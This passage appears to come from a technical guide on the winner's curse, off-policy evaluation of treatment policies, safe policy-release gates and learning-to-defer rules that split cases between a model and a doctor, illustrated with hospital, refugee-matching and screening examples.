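Choosing among twenty treatment plans is more like the platform than a two-way test. On the platform, cross-fitting had the least bias with few options, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as options were added. Shrinkage had the smallest average squared error with few options, and the bootstrap had a smaller one with more. A hospital should not count on the gap between its best two plans being big enough for the "large" row. In the biggest two-way experiments, a d of 0.8 is four standard errors of the difference. If each plan's score had a standard error of 4 points, the best two plans would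 have to be about 23 points apart to match that.

The uncorrected choice does well on regret because it uses all the data to decide which option wins. If two plans differ by Δ and the error in the difference between their scores has standard deviation s, the expected regret is

Δ · Φ(−Δ/s).

Suppose two plans truly differ by 4 points and each score has a standard error of 4 points. Choosing the plan with the higher score then loses 0.96 points on average, because it is sometimes the worse plan. Choosing with only half of the data raises the average loss to 1.23 points.

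Berman and colleagues gave each option the same number of people, so all the estimates were about equally reliable and shrinkage would not have changed their order. This explains the apparent conflict with titotal's simulation, in which the uncorrected choice was usually wrong. A hospital can therefore choose the highest-scoring plan when the model scores all the plans equally reliably, but it should correct for reliability before comparing an unusual plan with a standard treatment.

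Removing bias can also block a good release. Berman and colleagues warn that corrections tend to make estimates more variable, sometimes so much that a manager can no longer tell whether the winner is worth deploying. Suppose a program proposes a single plan that is truly 10 points better than the doctor's, and the error in the estimated lead has a standard deviation of 4 points. A gate that requires a lead of at least 1.96 standard deviations releases the plan 71% of the time. If a correction doubles the variance, that falls to 42%. For the simple gate, which requires only a positive lead, the release rate falls from 99% to 96%. The added variance therefore does the most harm when the gate requires a statistically significant lead, which is also when a correction is most likely to be used.

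### Errors that are not due to chance

All these methods correct for chance and assume that the scores were unbiased before selection. They don't correct a systematic error like the one about early discharge. Retraining on resampled records would even make the affected scores look reliable, because the error barely changes between models.

JOBSTART shows how far a result can fall for reasons other than luck. Training at the San Jose site, the best of the 13, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The US Department of Labor then tried the programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The winner's curse explains little of this drop. San Jose was so far ahead of the other JOBSTART sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3, and the replication results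 fell outside the range that either correction predicted.

Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the trial's standard errors, but these would need to be at least 72% larger to change that conclusion. Earlier researchers had suggested other causes, including the San Jose centre's close ties with local employers. The original estimate could have been accurate for San Jose but a poor guide to the programme's effects elsewhere.

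## Checking the gain against recorded outcomes

To find systematic errors, which corrections for chance don't remove, the hospital has to compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients. But each past patient received only one plan, so the hospital can't tell from the records whether it was the right one.

Recorded outcomes can be used to test a policy, which is a rule that assigns a decision to each case. The hospital's gate is a policy because it assigns every patient either the program's plan or the doctor's. A policy's value is the average outcome the hospital would get by following it, and its gain is that value minus the value of current practice.

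### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

Suppose each past patient received either drug A or drug B. For patient i, let xᵢ be the record, tᵢ the drug received, and yᵢ the outcome, which is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. A new policy π would give patient i drug π(xᵢ), and S(x, t) is the model's predicted chance that a patient with record x recovers on drug t.

Model-based evaluation fills in the missing outcomes with the model's predictions:

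V̂(model) = (1/n) · Σ S(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)).

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses no predictions. It keeps only the patients who happened to receive the drug that the policy would have chosen, and divides each outcome by p(tᵢ | xᵢ), the chance that such a patient had of receiving that drug:

V̂(IPW) = (1/n) · Σ 1[tᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · yᵢ / p(tᵢ | xᵢ).

The term 1[tᵢ = π(xᵢ)] equals 1 if patient i received the drug that π recommends and 0 otherwise. A matching patient who had a one-in-five chance of receiving that drug counts as five, to make up for the four similar patients who received the other drug.

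The doubly robust estimator, also known as augmented IPW, starts with the model's predictions and uses the matching patients to correct them:

V̂(DR) = (1/n) · Σ { S(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[tᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · (yᵢ − S(xᵢ, tᵢ)) / p(tᵢ | xᵢ) }.

For example, suppose that a lottery gave drug A to 80% of 1,000 patients and drug B to the rest:

| Patients | Drug | Number | Recovered | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
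| Fit | A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 80% |
| Fit | B | 100 | 80 (80%) | 70% |
| Frail | A | 400 | 240 (60%) | 60% |
| Frail | B | 100 | 60 (60%) | 70% |

The drugs work equally well, but the model has missed the effect of frailty among the few patients on drug B. A policy that follows the model gives drug A to fit patients and drug B to frail ones. The three methods then give these results:

- **Model-based:** The average prediction is (80 + 70)/2 = 75%, which is 5 points above the 70% who actually recovered.
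- **IPW:** The 320 recoveries among fit patients on drug A count 1.25 times each, or 400 in all. The 60 among frail patients on drug B count five times each, or 300. The total is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, so there is no gain.
- **Doubly robust:** The model was right about fit patients on drug A. It predicted 70 recoveries among frail patients on drug B, 10 more than occurred. Counted five times each, those 10 take 5 points off the model's 75%, which leaves 70%.

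The mistake is easy to find in the table because there are only two kinds of patient. It would be much harder to see with hundreds of recorded details per patient.

The model's predictions for drug B are right on average, because an error of +10 points for frail patients cancels an error of −10 for fit ones. But the policy gives drug B only to the frail patients, so only the +10 affects the estimate. In general, if e is the error of the score, the average model-based estimate is

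V(π) + E[e(x, π(x))].

The last term is the average error on the decisions the policy makes. It can be large even if the average error over all past decisions is zero.

### What the records must contain

IPW requires the probability that each past decision would be made. A lottery or randomized trial provides these probabilities exactly. Otherwise, the hospital has to estimate them from the records. With enough data, the doubly robust estimator gives the right answer if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are correct.

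Both methods also need overlap, meaning that every decision the new policy makes must have had some chance of occurring in the past. Plan 14 fails this condition because its doses are untried. The hospital could group similar plans into a few types and evaluate a policy that chooses among them, but it would learn little about any one unusual plan.

There must also be no hidden causes, meaning that among patients with the same record, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would have done under each treatment. The unrecorded allergy breaks this condition, because only patients without it received the usual drug. IPW would therefore estimate that 80% would recover if everyone received that drug, slightly more than the 79.6% under the doctor's choices. The true figure is 78%, so the IPW estimate would favor a change that harms patients. The doubly robust estimate would have the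 same error, because the allergy is missing from the model's data too.

Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. This is usually reasonable for drugs but less so for job placements, where people may compete for the same vacancies.

Even when all the conditions hold, IPW is noisy because it discards most of the records and gives large weights to some of the rest. In the two-drug example, its standard error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 2.7 for the doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust estimator's 95% interval therefore runs from about 65% to 75% and barely includes the model's false estimate. If the hospital had chosen at random among 20 treatments, only about 50 of the 1,000 patients would have received the treatment the new policy recommends, and IPW's standard error would be about 12 points.

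### An accurate model and a useless policy

Partly because IPW is noisy, researchers often use model-based evaluation instead. They usually defend it by showing that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, that past decisions were random, that the model is flexible enough to fit the truth, or that they trained separate models to choose the policy and to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that an evaluation can pass all these checks and still show a large false gain.

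Their first example has a single variable, which we can treat as the dose of a drug from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a maximum at dose t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at dose 1. Past patients received doses spread evenly over the whole range. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and with unlimited data its slope is

(1 + t₀)/2 · y_max,

where y_max is the outcome at the best dose. Because the line always rises, the policy gives everyone the full dose.

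Suppose the best dose is 0.99 and the best outcome is 100. The line then explains about 96% of the variation in outcomes. It predicts an outcome of 99.5 at the full dose, where the true outcome is zero. Doses chosen at random would give an average outcome of 50, so an analyst who trusted the model and chose the full dose would expect to double that average but would get zero.

Training a second model on separate data doesn't help, because with unlimited data both models would be the same line. This error is called misspecification, which means that the analyst's family of models doesn't contain the true relationship. The line fits badly only at doses above 0.99, which just 1% of past patients received but the policy assigns to everyone.

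Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a treatment that goes from perfect to useless over the last hundredth of a dose is unrealistic, but they argue that the example needs this sudden drop only because it has one variable. With many variables, there are many more rare combinations where a generally accurate model could be wrong.

### How regularization can create a false gain

A more flexible model avoids misspecification but usually needs regularization, a penalty or restriction that stops it from fitting noise. In the second example from Bastani and colleagues, regularization creates a false gain even though the family of models includes the true one.

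Suppose recovery rises by 10 points on a health scale for each standard deviation of fitness, whichever of two drugs a patient receives. Nearly everyone in the records received the usual drug. It is hard to tell from those records whether fitness matters for all patients or only for those on the usual drug, so the model could assign the 10 points to either effect or split them between the two.

The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Assigning all 10 points to one effect gives a penalty of 10² = 100, while assigning 5 to each gives 5² + 5² = 50, so the model splits the points evenly. Its predictions for the usual drug are still correct, but it predicts that fitness matters only half as much on the alternative.

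For a patient one standard deviation less fit than average, the model predicts a loss of 10 points on the usual drug and 5 on the alternative. The policy switches all the less fit patients to the alternative. If b is the true effect of fitness, the predicted gain over all patients is

b / (2√(2π)),

or about 2 points when b is 10. The true gain is zero. A model trained on a separate set of records would split the effect in much the same way, so sample splitting would appear to confirm the gain.

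In the proof, the alternative becomes rarer as the records accumulate. If its share stayed fixed, enough data would eventually separate the two effects and the false gain would disappear. The example is therefore most relevant to treatments that few patients have received, and a program searching for unusual plans is likely to propose such treatments.

### A survey of published gains

Bastani and colleagues also checked how often published research relies on this method. They used a language model to screen 875 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024, then read 111 in full. They found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision, and evaluated the result on past records. All but two of these used model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it.

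Of the 53 papers, 25 cited the model's accuracy to defend the practice and 19 cited its stability. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. Sixteen papers were about healthcare.

The survey covers one journal, and its screening favoured papers whose abstracts reported an improvement. It shows that the practice is common in such papers, but it doesn't measure how many of the reported gains were false.

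### The refugee-matching dispute

The most detailed test of these concerns comes from refugee resettlement. US agencies decide where to place arriving refugees who have no ties to a particular city, and record who has a job after 90 days. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed using a predictive model to match refugees with locations. Narges Ahani and colleagues developed a similar system in 2021. The two teams used model-based evaluation to estimate that better matching would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

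Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the 2018 setting but in which no matching could raise the average chance of employment. Each refugee's chance was the average of two numbers, one depending only on the refugee and the other only on the location. All 43 locations were full, so moving one refugee meant swapping them with another, which raised one person's chance by exactly as much as it lowered the other's.

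They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to place 1,000 more, and repeated the placement 250 times. With the 2018 team's method, which uses boosted trees (many small decision trees added together), the model-based estimate was a gain of around 60%. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, but which kind did worst depended on the simulation's settings.

Ahani's team had defended its estimates by retraining the model on resampled records and re-evaluating the same placements. In the simulation, this left the false gain about as large for the kind of model the team had used. For boosted trees, the false gain shrank but was still large. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) was right on average but too noisy to be useful. If the 43 locations had been the same size, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would have gone to the location that the new policy chose.

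Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem. An organization has enough records to train a model that looks accurate, but too few to show with IPW that the model is wrong. They also say that the simulation does not prove the real matching policies ineffective.

The original team replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which applied IPW and two doubly robust estimators to records of real placements from a large US resettlement agency. One analysis used the exact data, models and placements from 2018. Another used newer models with placements from 2016. The team also tried pooling the smallest locations, so that the algorithm would choose the pool and the location within it would be assigned at random.

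The table shows four of their ten sets of results, with 95% intervals. Gains are in percentage points over actual employment rates of about 34%. For each location, the local version of the doubly robust estimator replaces the chance of placement with the share of refugees matched to that location who had actually gone there.

| Data | Model-based | IPW | Doubly robust | Doubly robust, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
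| 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
| 2018 study, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |
| 2016 placements | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| 2016 placements, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |

Every estimate across the ten sets was positive, and only six of the 30 intervals extended below zero. The model-based figure was lower than the alternative estimate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were consistently too optimistic. But the 30 comparisons are not independent, because the two sets of placements overlap by nine months and many of the estimates use the same refugees.

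The intervals are also very wide. For the unpooled 2018 data, the standard doubly robust interval includes both zero and the model's 13.2 points, so that result alone is consistent with either an accurate prediction or no gain at all. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. The evidence for some real gain is fairly good, but it is too imprecise to show that the model's estimate of its size was accurate.

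This analysis depends on the assumption that the agency's past placements were close to random. Bansak and colleagues base that assumption on their own checks and on conversations with the agency. Some case officers may have considered recorded details such as education, so the researchers repeated the analysis using estimated placement probabilities and again found gains.

They suggest that regularization may explain why their models did not overestimate the gain. Boosted trees limit the size and influence of each tree, which can pull predictions toward the average. If the models capture enough of the differences between locations to find good matches but underestimate their size, the real gain could exceed the predicted one. The newer models are Bayesian, which makes them less vulnerable to the winner's curse if their prior is reasonable.

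This explanation is plausible, but Bansak and colleagues did not test it directly. It is also compatible with the ridge example, because regularization can both shrink real differences and create false ones. The simulation had no real differences in how well refugees suited particular locations, so any such difference a model predicted was false.

Both teams have an interest in the dispute, since three of the reply's six authors wrote the 2018 study and Bastani's team has proposed a rival approach. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In a footnote to their revised paper, Bastani and colleagues say that the other team developed its new estimates "to rigorously establish performance gains". The simulation shows that a model can estimate a 60% gain when no gain is possible. The reply uses methods that check the model against outcomes, and shows that matching probably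 would have helped in the real data. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a model-based estimate alone, nor assume that the estimated gain is false.

### Releasing a policy only when a lower bound is positive

The hospital can turn this kind of check into a gate for whole policies. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for policies that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff:

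1. Split the records at random. Cho and colleagues used 20% for choosing a policy and 80% for testing it.
2. Choose a candidate policy with the first part.
3. On the second part, estimate the candidate's gain over the current policy, ĝ, and the standard error of that estimate, s.
4. Compute the lower bound L = ĝ − z · s. For a 5% error tolerance, z is 1.645.
5. Release the new policy if L is above zero. Otherwise keep the current one.

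With enough data, the chance of adopting a policy worse than the current one is at most 5%. The share of released policies that are worse could still be higher than 5%. If nearly all the candidates are useless, the few that pass by luck could make up most of the releases.

In the two-drug example with 1,000 patients, the IPW estimate of the gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The hospital would therefore need an estimated gain of at least 5.9 points, and a policy with a true gain of 5 points would pass only about 40% of the time. Policies often fail this check only because there are too few records. With 10,000 patients, the required gain would fall to 1.9 points and the same policy would almost always pass.

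Whether a policy passes can also depend on the estimator. If the gate required the whole 95% interval to be above zero, the 2018 refugee policy would pass with all three estimators when small locations were pooled, but only with the local doubly robust estimator when they were not. A designer who chose the estimator after seeing the results could often find one that passed, so the hospital should fix the estimator, the pooling and the tolerance in advance.

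This kind of gate builds on high-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015. According to Cho and colleagues, that method compares the new policy with a fixed number for the baseline's performance, although the baseline's performance is often uncertain too. One version gives a guarantee for any sample size, but its bounds are so conservative that it found no improvements in their experiments, even though at least half of the candidates beat the baseline.

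Cho and colleagues use doubly robust estimates, which lack that guarantee for small samples but give tighter bounds. At a 5% tolerance in two simulations, their gates released a better policy more than twice as often as a less cautious version of the 2015 method. With data from a French trial of job counselling, they released one about 50% more often.

They also let the gate test several cutoffs at once, such as treating everyone over 50, 55 or 60. The lower bounds must then all hold at once 95% of the time. For three independent estimates, this would raise z from 1.645 to about 2.12. The increase is smaller here because the three policies treat most patients the same way, so their estimates are correlated.

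The separate test records are essential even with IPW, because a search that selects policies by their IPW estimates can exploit errors in those estimates, even though the estimate for any single policy is unbiased. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, simulated a search that started with the current policy and replaced it whenever a new one had a higher IPW estimate on the same 1,000 records. The estimate rose steadily over 1,000 attempts, but when the starting policy was already close to the best possible, the search ended with a substantially worse one.

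Saito and Nomura made the search safer by ranking policies on a lower bound and mixing each new policy with the current one. The mixing became stronger when the current policy kept outperforming the new ones. In the simulation with a near-optimal current policy, the mixing contributed far more to the improvement than the lower bound did.

### Choosing a policy whose gain can be verified

Lower bounds penalize policies whose gains are hard to measure, so the hospital might do better to consider how hard the gain will be to measure when it designs a policy. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) look for policies with a good combination of expected gain and expected z-score (the estimated gain divided by its standard error).

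Their policies can assign treatments with probabilities as well as with certainty. Let π(t | x) be the new chance of treatment t and p(t | x) the old one. The IPW estimate of the gain is

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · (wᵢ − 1), with wᵢ = π(tᵢ | xᵢ) / p(tᵢ | xᵢ).

If the new policy keeps the old chances for a patient, wᵢ is 1 and the patient adds neither gain nor noise to the estimate. The easiest policy to verify therefore stays close to the old one for patients with highly variable outcomes and changes more for patients with large, predictable gains.

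For example, suppose a drug adds 2 points to every patient's health score, and a coin toss decided who received it in the past. The score has a standard deviation of 5 points for 100 patients and 20 points for another 100. Giving everyone the drug would raise the expected score by 1 point per patient over the coin toss. If the analyst subtracts the average score from each score, the expected z-score is 0.97, and the policy would pass a 5% gate about 25% of the time.

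The easiest policy to verify gives the drug to everyone in the less variable group and to about 53% of the others. Its expected gain is only 0.53 points, but its expected z-score is 2.06 and it passes about 66% of the time. It is frustrating for the patients in the more variable group who don't get the drug, because they would benefit just as much. The hospital could start with this policy and collect more data on the more variable group before expanding it.

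Bastani and colleagues tested the method on a trial in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients received one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. A model predicted that choosing the best message for each patient would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The IPW estimate on separate records was a 3.5% increase, which was not statistically significant. The estimated increase for a policy from the new method was similar, but significant at the 95% level. That policy assigned a single message with certainty to about 47% of patients and kept some randomness for the rest.

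A more cautious policy achieved about half that increase but passed at the 99% level. But these results are for policies chosen by their performance on the test records, and Bastani and colleagues themselves recommend choosing one policy before the test. It is somewhat reassuring that none of their policies achieved a significant improvement in simulated refugee placements where no gain was possible.

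### When the old rule left nothing to chance

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) can't evaluate a change to a rule that always made the same decision for the same kind of person. If a hospital gives a drug to every patient aged 60 or over and to nobody younger, it has no records of younger patients on the drug. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* covers this kind of rule, using the example of a pretrial risk assessment that flags defendants who score above a fixed threshold.

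The method calculates the worst outcome consistent with the records and an assumed limit on how quickly outcomes can change. Suppose 75% of 60-year-olds recover on the drug, and the hospital assumes this rate changes by at most 1 percentage point per year of age. At least 70% of 55-year-olds should then recover on it. If 66% of patients in their fifties recover without the drug, the hospital can safely extend it to everyone aged 52 or over.

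The safety guarantee follows from choosing the policy with the best worst case:

V(old) = worst case(old) ≤ worst case(new) ≤ V(new).

The old policy's worst case equals its true value because the hospital has seen its results. The hospital switches only if the new policy's worst case is at least as good. The new policy's true value can't be lower than its worst case, so it is at least as high as the old policy's. With limited records, the bounds also have to allow for sampling error.

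The guarantee depends on the assumed limit, which the hospital can't confirm from its records for patients who never received the drug. If recovery could change by 2 points per year instead of 1, the hospital could extend the drug only to patients aged 56 or over. With no limit, the worst case would be that no younger patient recovers, and the hospital would have to keep its old rule.

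## Deciding case by case between the system and a person

A policy can raise average recovery and still make one group of patients worse off, if doctors treat that group better than the system does. The hospital could instead choose between the system and the doctor for each kind of patient. Learning to defer means training a rule that sends each case to the system or to a person, whichever is predicted to do better.

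### From Chow's rule to deferral

The idea grew out of classifiers that may decline to answer, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970. Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. If the most likely diagnosis has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer only if 1 − p is at most c, that is, if p is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier needs to be at least 90% sure.

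Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, which assumes that whoever takes over does equally well on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) illustrate the problem with a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. The model would pass those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at detecting them than the model is. Their alternative accounts for the person's error rate on each kind of case.

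Let ℓ_S(x) be the expected true loss when patients with record x get the system's plan, and ℓ_H(x) the expected true loss when the doctor decides. In the hospital, this loss is the chance that the patient does not recover. Let c be the cost of asking the doctor, in the same units, and let r(x) be 1 if the rule sends the patient to the doctor and 0 otherwise. The average total cost is

E[(1 − r) · ℓ_S + r · (ℓ_H + c)] = E[ℓ_S] + E[r · (ℓ_H + c − ℓ_S)].

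The choice of r affects only the last term, which is smallest if r is 1 exactly when the bracket is negative. The best rule therefore defers when

ℓ_H(x) + c < ℓ_S(x).

If the person never makes a mistake, ℓ_H is zero and this reduces to Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues prove more generally that the two approaches are equivalent whenever the person's loss is the same on every case.

The deferral rule compares average true losses over many similar patients, whereas the gate compares two proxy scores for a single patient's plans, and those scores may partly reflect luck. The deferral rule also works before the doctor writes a plan, so the doctor needs to write plans only for the patients it sends over.

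Deferral can make use of information that only the doctor has. In the allergy example, 22% of patients would not recover if everyone with the same record got the usual drug, compared with about 20.4% when the doctor chooses. The rule can't identify which patients have the allergy, but it can learn that the doctor does better with this group. It will then send the whole group to the doctor if the penalty for asking is less than about 1.6 percentage points per patient.

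The gate does have one advantage, because the doctor's plan is available for the comparison. A departure from the usual drug is a sign of an allergy. If doctors write a plan for every patient anyway, the hospital could include it in x and let the rule learn which departures tend to be justified.

### A system that is better on average

Suppose we can use their records to sort 1,000 patients into three groups. The system's plans often include early discharge, which works badly for people who live alone. For simplicity, assume that patients in the same group have the same chance of recovery when their plans come from the same source, while errors in the scores vary from patient to patient.

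| Patients | Number | Not recovering on the doctor's plan | Not recovering on the system's plan | Share of plans the gate releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with others, one illness | 500 | 30% | 22% | 90% |
| Living with others, several illnesses | 300 | 40% | 36% | 75% |
| Living alone | 200 | 35% | 50% | 90% |

The gate releases so many plans for patients living alone because the model predicts that only 27% of these patients will not recover on the system's plan. Suppose also that the hospital values the time a doctor takes to write one plan as much as a 2-percentage-point increase in one patient's chance of recovery. The time needed to write fifty plans is then worth as much as one patient's recovery.

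| Rule | Patients who do not recover | Cost of the doctors' time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor decides for everyone | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| Always release the system's plan | 318 | 0 | 318 |
| Score gate | 322 | 20 | 342 |
| Defer for patients living alone | 288 | 4 | 292 |

The system is better than the doctors on average, so always releasing its plans beats leaving everything to the doctors. The gate does slightly worse than always releasing, even before we count anyone's time. It loses seven recoveries by holding back 125 plans for patients who live with others, and gains three by holding back 20 plans for patients who live alone. Deferral produces 30 more recoveries than always releasing, and is worth using as long as the penalty for asking a doctor is below 15 points per patient.

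*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while a model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. A second model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody gives the hospital ℓ_S and ℓ_H, so it has to learn them from past cases. Madras and colleagues train the system to minimize

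Σ [(1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, system's answer) + sᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, person's answer)],

where yᵢ is the true answer and sᵢ is 1 if the case goes to the person. In the simplest version, they add two cutoffs to a finished model's score. A score below the lower cutoff means no disease, a score above the upper one means disease, and anything in between goes to the person. A more flexible version lets the decision depend on the whole record, which it must do to treat patients living alone differently from others with the same score. Because real human decisions were hard to get, Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers.

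Counting errors directly makes training difficult, because the count jumps whenever an answer flips from right to wrong. A surrogate loss is a smoother quantity that training can minimize instead. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, construct one by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives each diagnosis i a weight pᵢ and deferral a weight p_defer, and the weights add up to 1. For a case with true diagnosis y and human diagnosis m, the loss is

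L = −log p_y − 1[m = y] · log p_defer.

The second term counts only if the person was right. To see why this works, consider all cases with the same record. Let ηᵢ be the chance that diagnosis i is correct, and q the chance that the person is right. The average loss is then

−Σ ηᵢ · log pᵢ − q · log p_defer,

which is smallest when each weight is proportional to the number in front of its logarithm:

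pᵢ = ηᵢ / (1 + q) and p_defer = q / (1 + q).

Deferral therefore gets the largest weight exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. If the best guess has a 70% chance of being correct and the doctor has an 80% chance, the guess gets a weight of 0.39, deferral gets 0.44, and the case goes to the doctor. A loss that leads to the best rule is called consistent.

A designer could also train two separate models, one to diagnose and one to predict whether the person will be right, and compare their confidence. With enough data and flexible models, this gives the same rule as joint training. Joint training helps most when data are scarce, because it can fit a limited model to the cases the model will handle and leave the rest to the person. On a standard set of small images with a simulated expert, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy from 2,000 examples, compared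 with 62.3% for separate models. With the full training set, the average advantage was about 1 point.

Such comparisons can reverse when asking a person counts against the system. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the simulated expert's answers followed those of real annotators. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and separate models 95.1%, but the jointly trained system answered only 52% of cases itself, while the separate models answered 79%. At those settings, separate models would do better overall if asking a person were counted as more than about 4% as bad as an error.

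Deferral can also widen the difference between groups. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier of offensive tweets with a simulated expert, and compared how often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English and if they weren't. The difference between the two rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.45 for the combination with separate models. A hospital should therefore check the results for each group of patients as well as the total.

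Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that with a limited family of models, minimizing the 2020 loss, or many of its successors, is not guaranteed to find a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no errors, even if the family contains them. Some newer losses provide this guarantee.

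### Adding deferral to a finished model

A hospital that buys its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, so the deferral rule has to be added afterwards. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) develops loss functions for this two-stage approach, in which the predictor stays fixed and a separate model learns which of several experts should take each case.

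The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of that paper, describes the method. CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case. It estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better.

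These estimates can be noisy even with a large data set. The researchers trained the rule for UK breast screening on 12,169 cases, but only 243 were cancers. Many different cutoffs would have fitted such data equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates over neighbouring scores before it compares them.

The UK test used past mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms while finding as many cancers, and cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC did better than both the AI and the clinicians for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues show that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly.

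All of these results come from past records, so no radiologist knew that a case had been deferred. A rule based only on a confidence score also can't distinguish between cases with the same score. In the hospital, system plans for patients living alone have an average score of 73, and many patients living with others also have plans that score 73.

### Training on the proxy

Deferral loses its advantage if the hospital trains the rule on the model's predictions instead of true outcomes. The model predicts that 27% of patients living alone will not recover on the system's plan, compared with 35% on the doctor's. A rule trained on those predictions would send everyone to the system, and 318 patients would not recover.

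The hospital could not see the mistake in its own figures. Judged by the model's predictions, the faulty rule has a total loss of 272 and the correct rule has a loss of 292, because the correct rule sends 200 patients to doctors for no apparent benefit. The hospital would conclude that deferring increases the loss by 20 points, when it actually reduces it by 26. The faulty rule would still avoid some of the gate's chance mistakes, because it averages over many patients.

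This can happen with data that look like ground truth. Mozannar and Sontag ran one experiment on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. A rule trained on such labels learns whether the system or the person tends to agree with the reports, but the one that agrees isn't always right about the patient. CheXpert also has a validation set of 200 patients labelled by three radiologists, and a small set like this is better for checking a deferral rule.

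### Outcomes, experts and unfamiliar patients

Deferral works well for diagnosis because a biopsy can show whether the system and the doctor were each right. For treatments, the hospital sees only the outcome of the plan the patient received. To compare the two plans, it could randomly assign the system's or the doctor's in cases where the doctor considers both acceptable.

With 100 patients on each plan, the estimated difference between the plans would have a standard error of about 7 points. That would usually be enough to detect the 15-point difference among patients living alone. To measure the 4-point difference among patients with several illnesses with the same relative precision, the hospital would need more than 1,000 patients on each plan. It might reasonably use deferral only for the large differences and choose a default for the rest.

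Diagnoses have a milder version of the same problem. If only patients with a suspicious result get a biopsy, nobody discovers the cancers that the system missed, and the system looks better than it is. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 result by Begg and Greenes that an analysis has to allow for this selective checking. To allow for it, a hospital can have doctors check a random share of the cases the system handles alone and weight those cases as IPW does. Without these checks, the hospital would also stop collecting paired human and system decisions for every kind of patient the rule sends to the system.

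Ham and colleagues use a paired sample of this kind to learn how an AI judge's reports relate to human verdicts, which they treat as the truth. They aim to test, as cheaply as possible, whether a whole collection of outputs meets a standard. In their simulations, combining AI judgements with selective human checks cost up to 39% less than using the cheaper of the two sources alone. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. A person's answer adds less when the AI's report has already settled most of the question, so it can make sense to ask a person only after certain reports.

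A rule trained on one doctor's decisions may fail for the next. If a new doctor took over the patients living alone and 55% of them did not recover, the rule would keep sending these patients to the doctor, although the system's plans would now be better. Madras and colleagues treat the person as fixed but suggest training on decisions from many people, since people's errors often have common patterns. More recent work, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), addresses the problem directly. Until the hospital has enough of a new doctor's decisions, an average over similar doctors is a sensible starting point.

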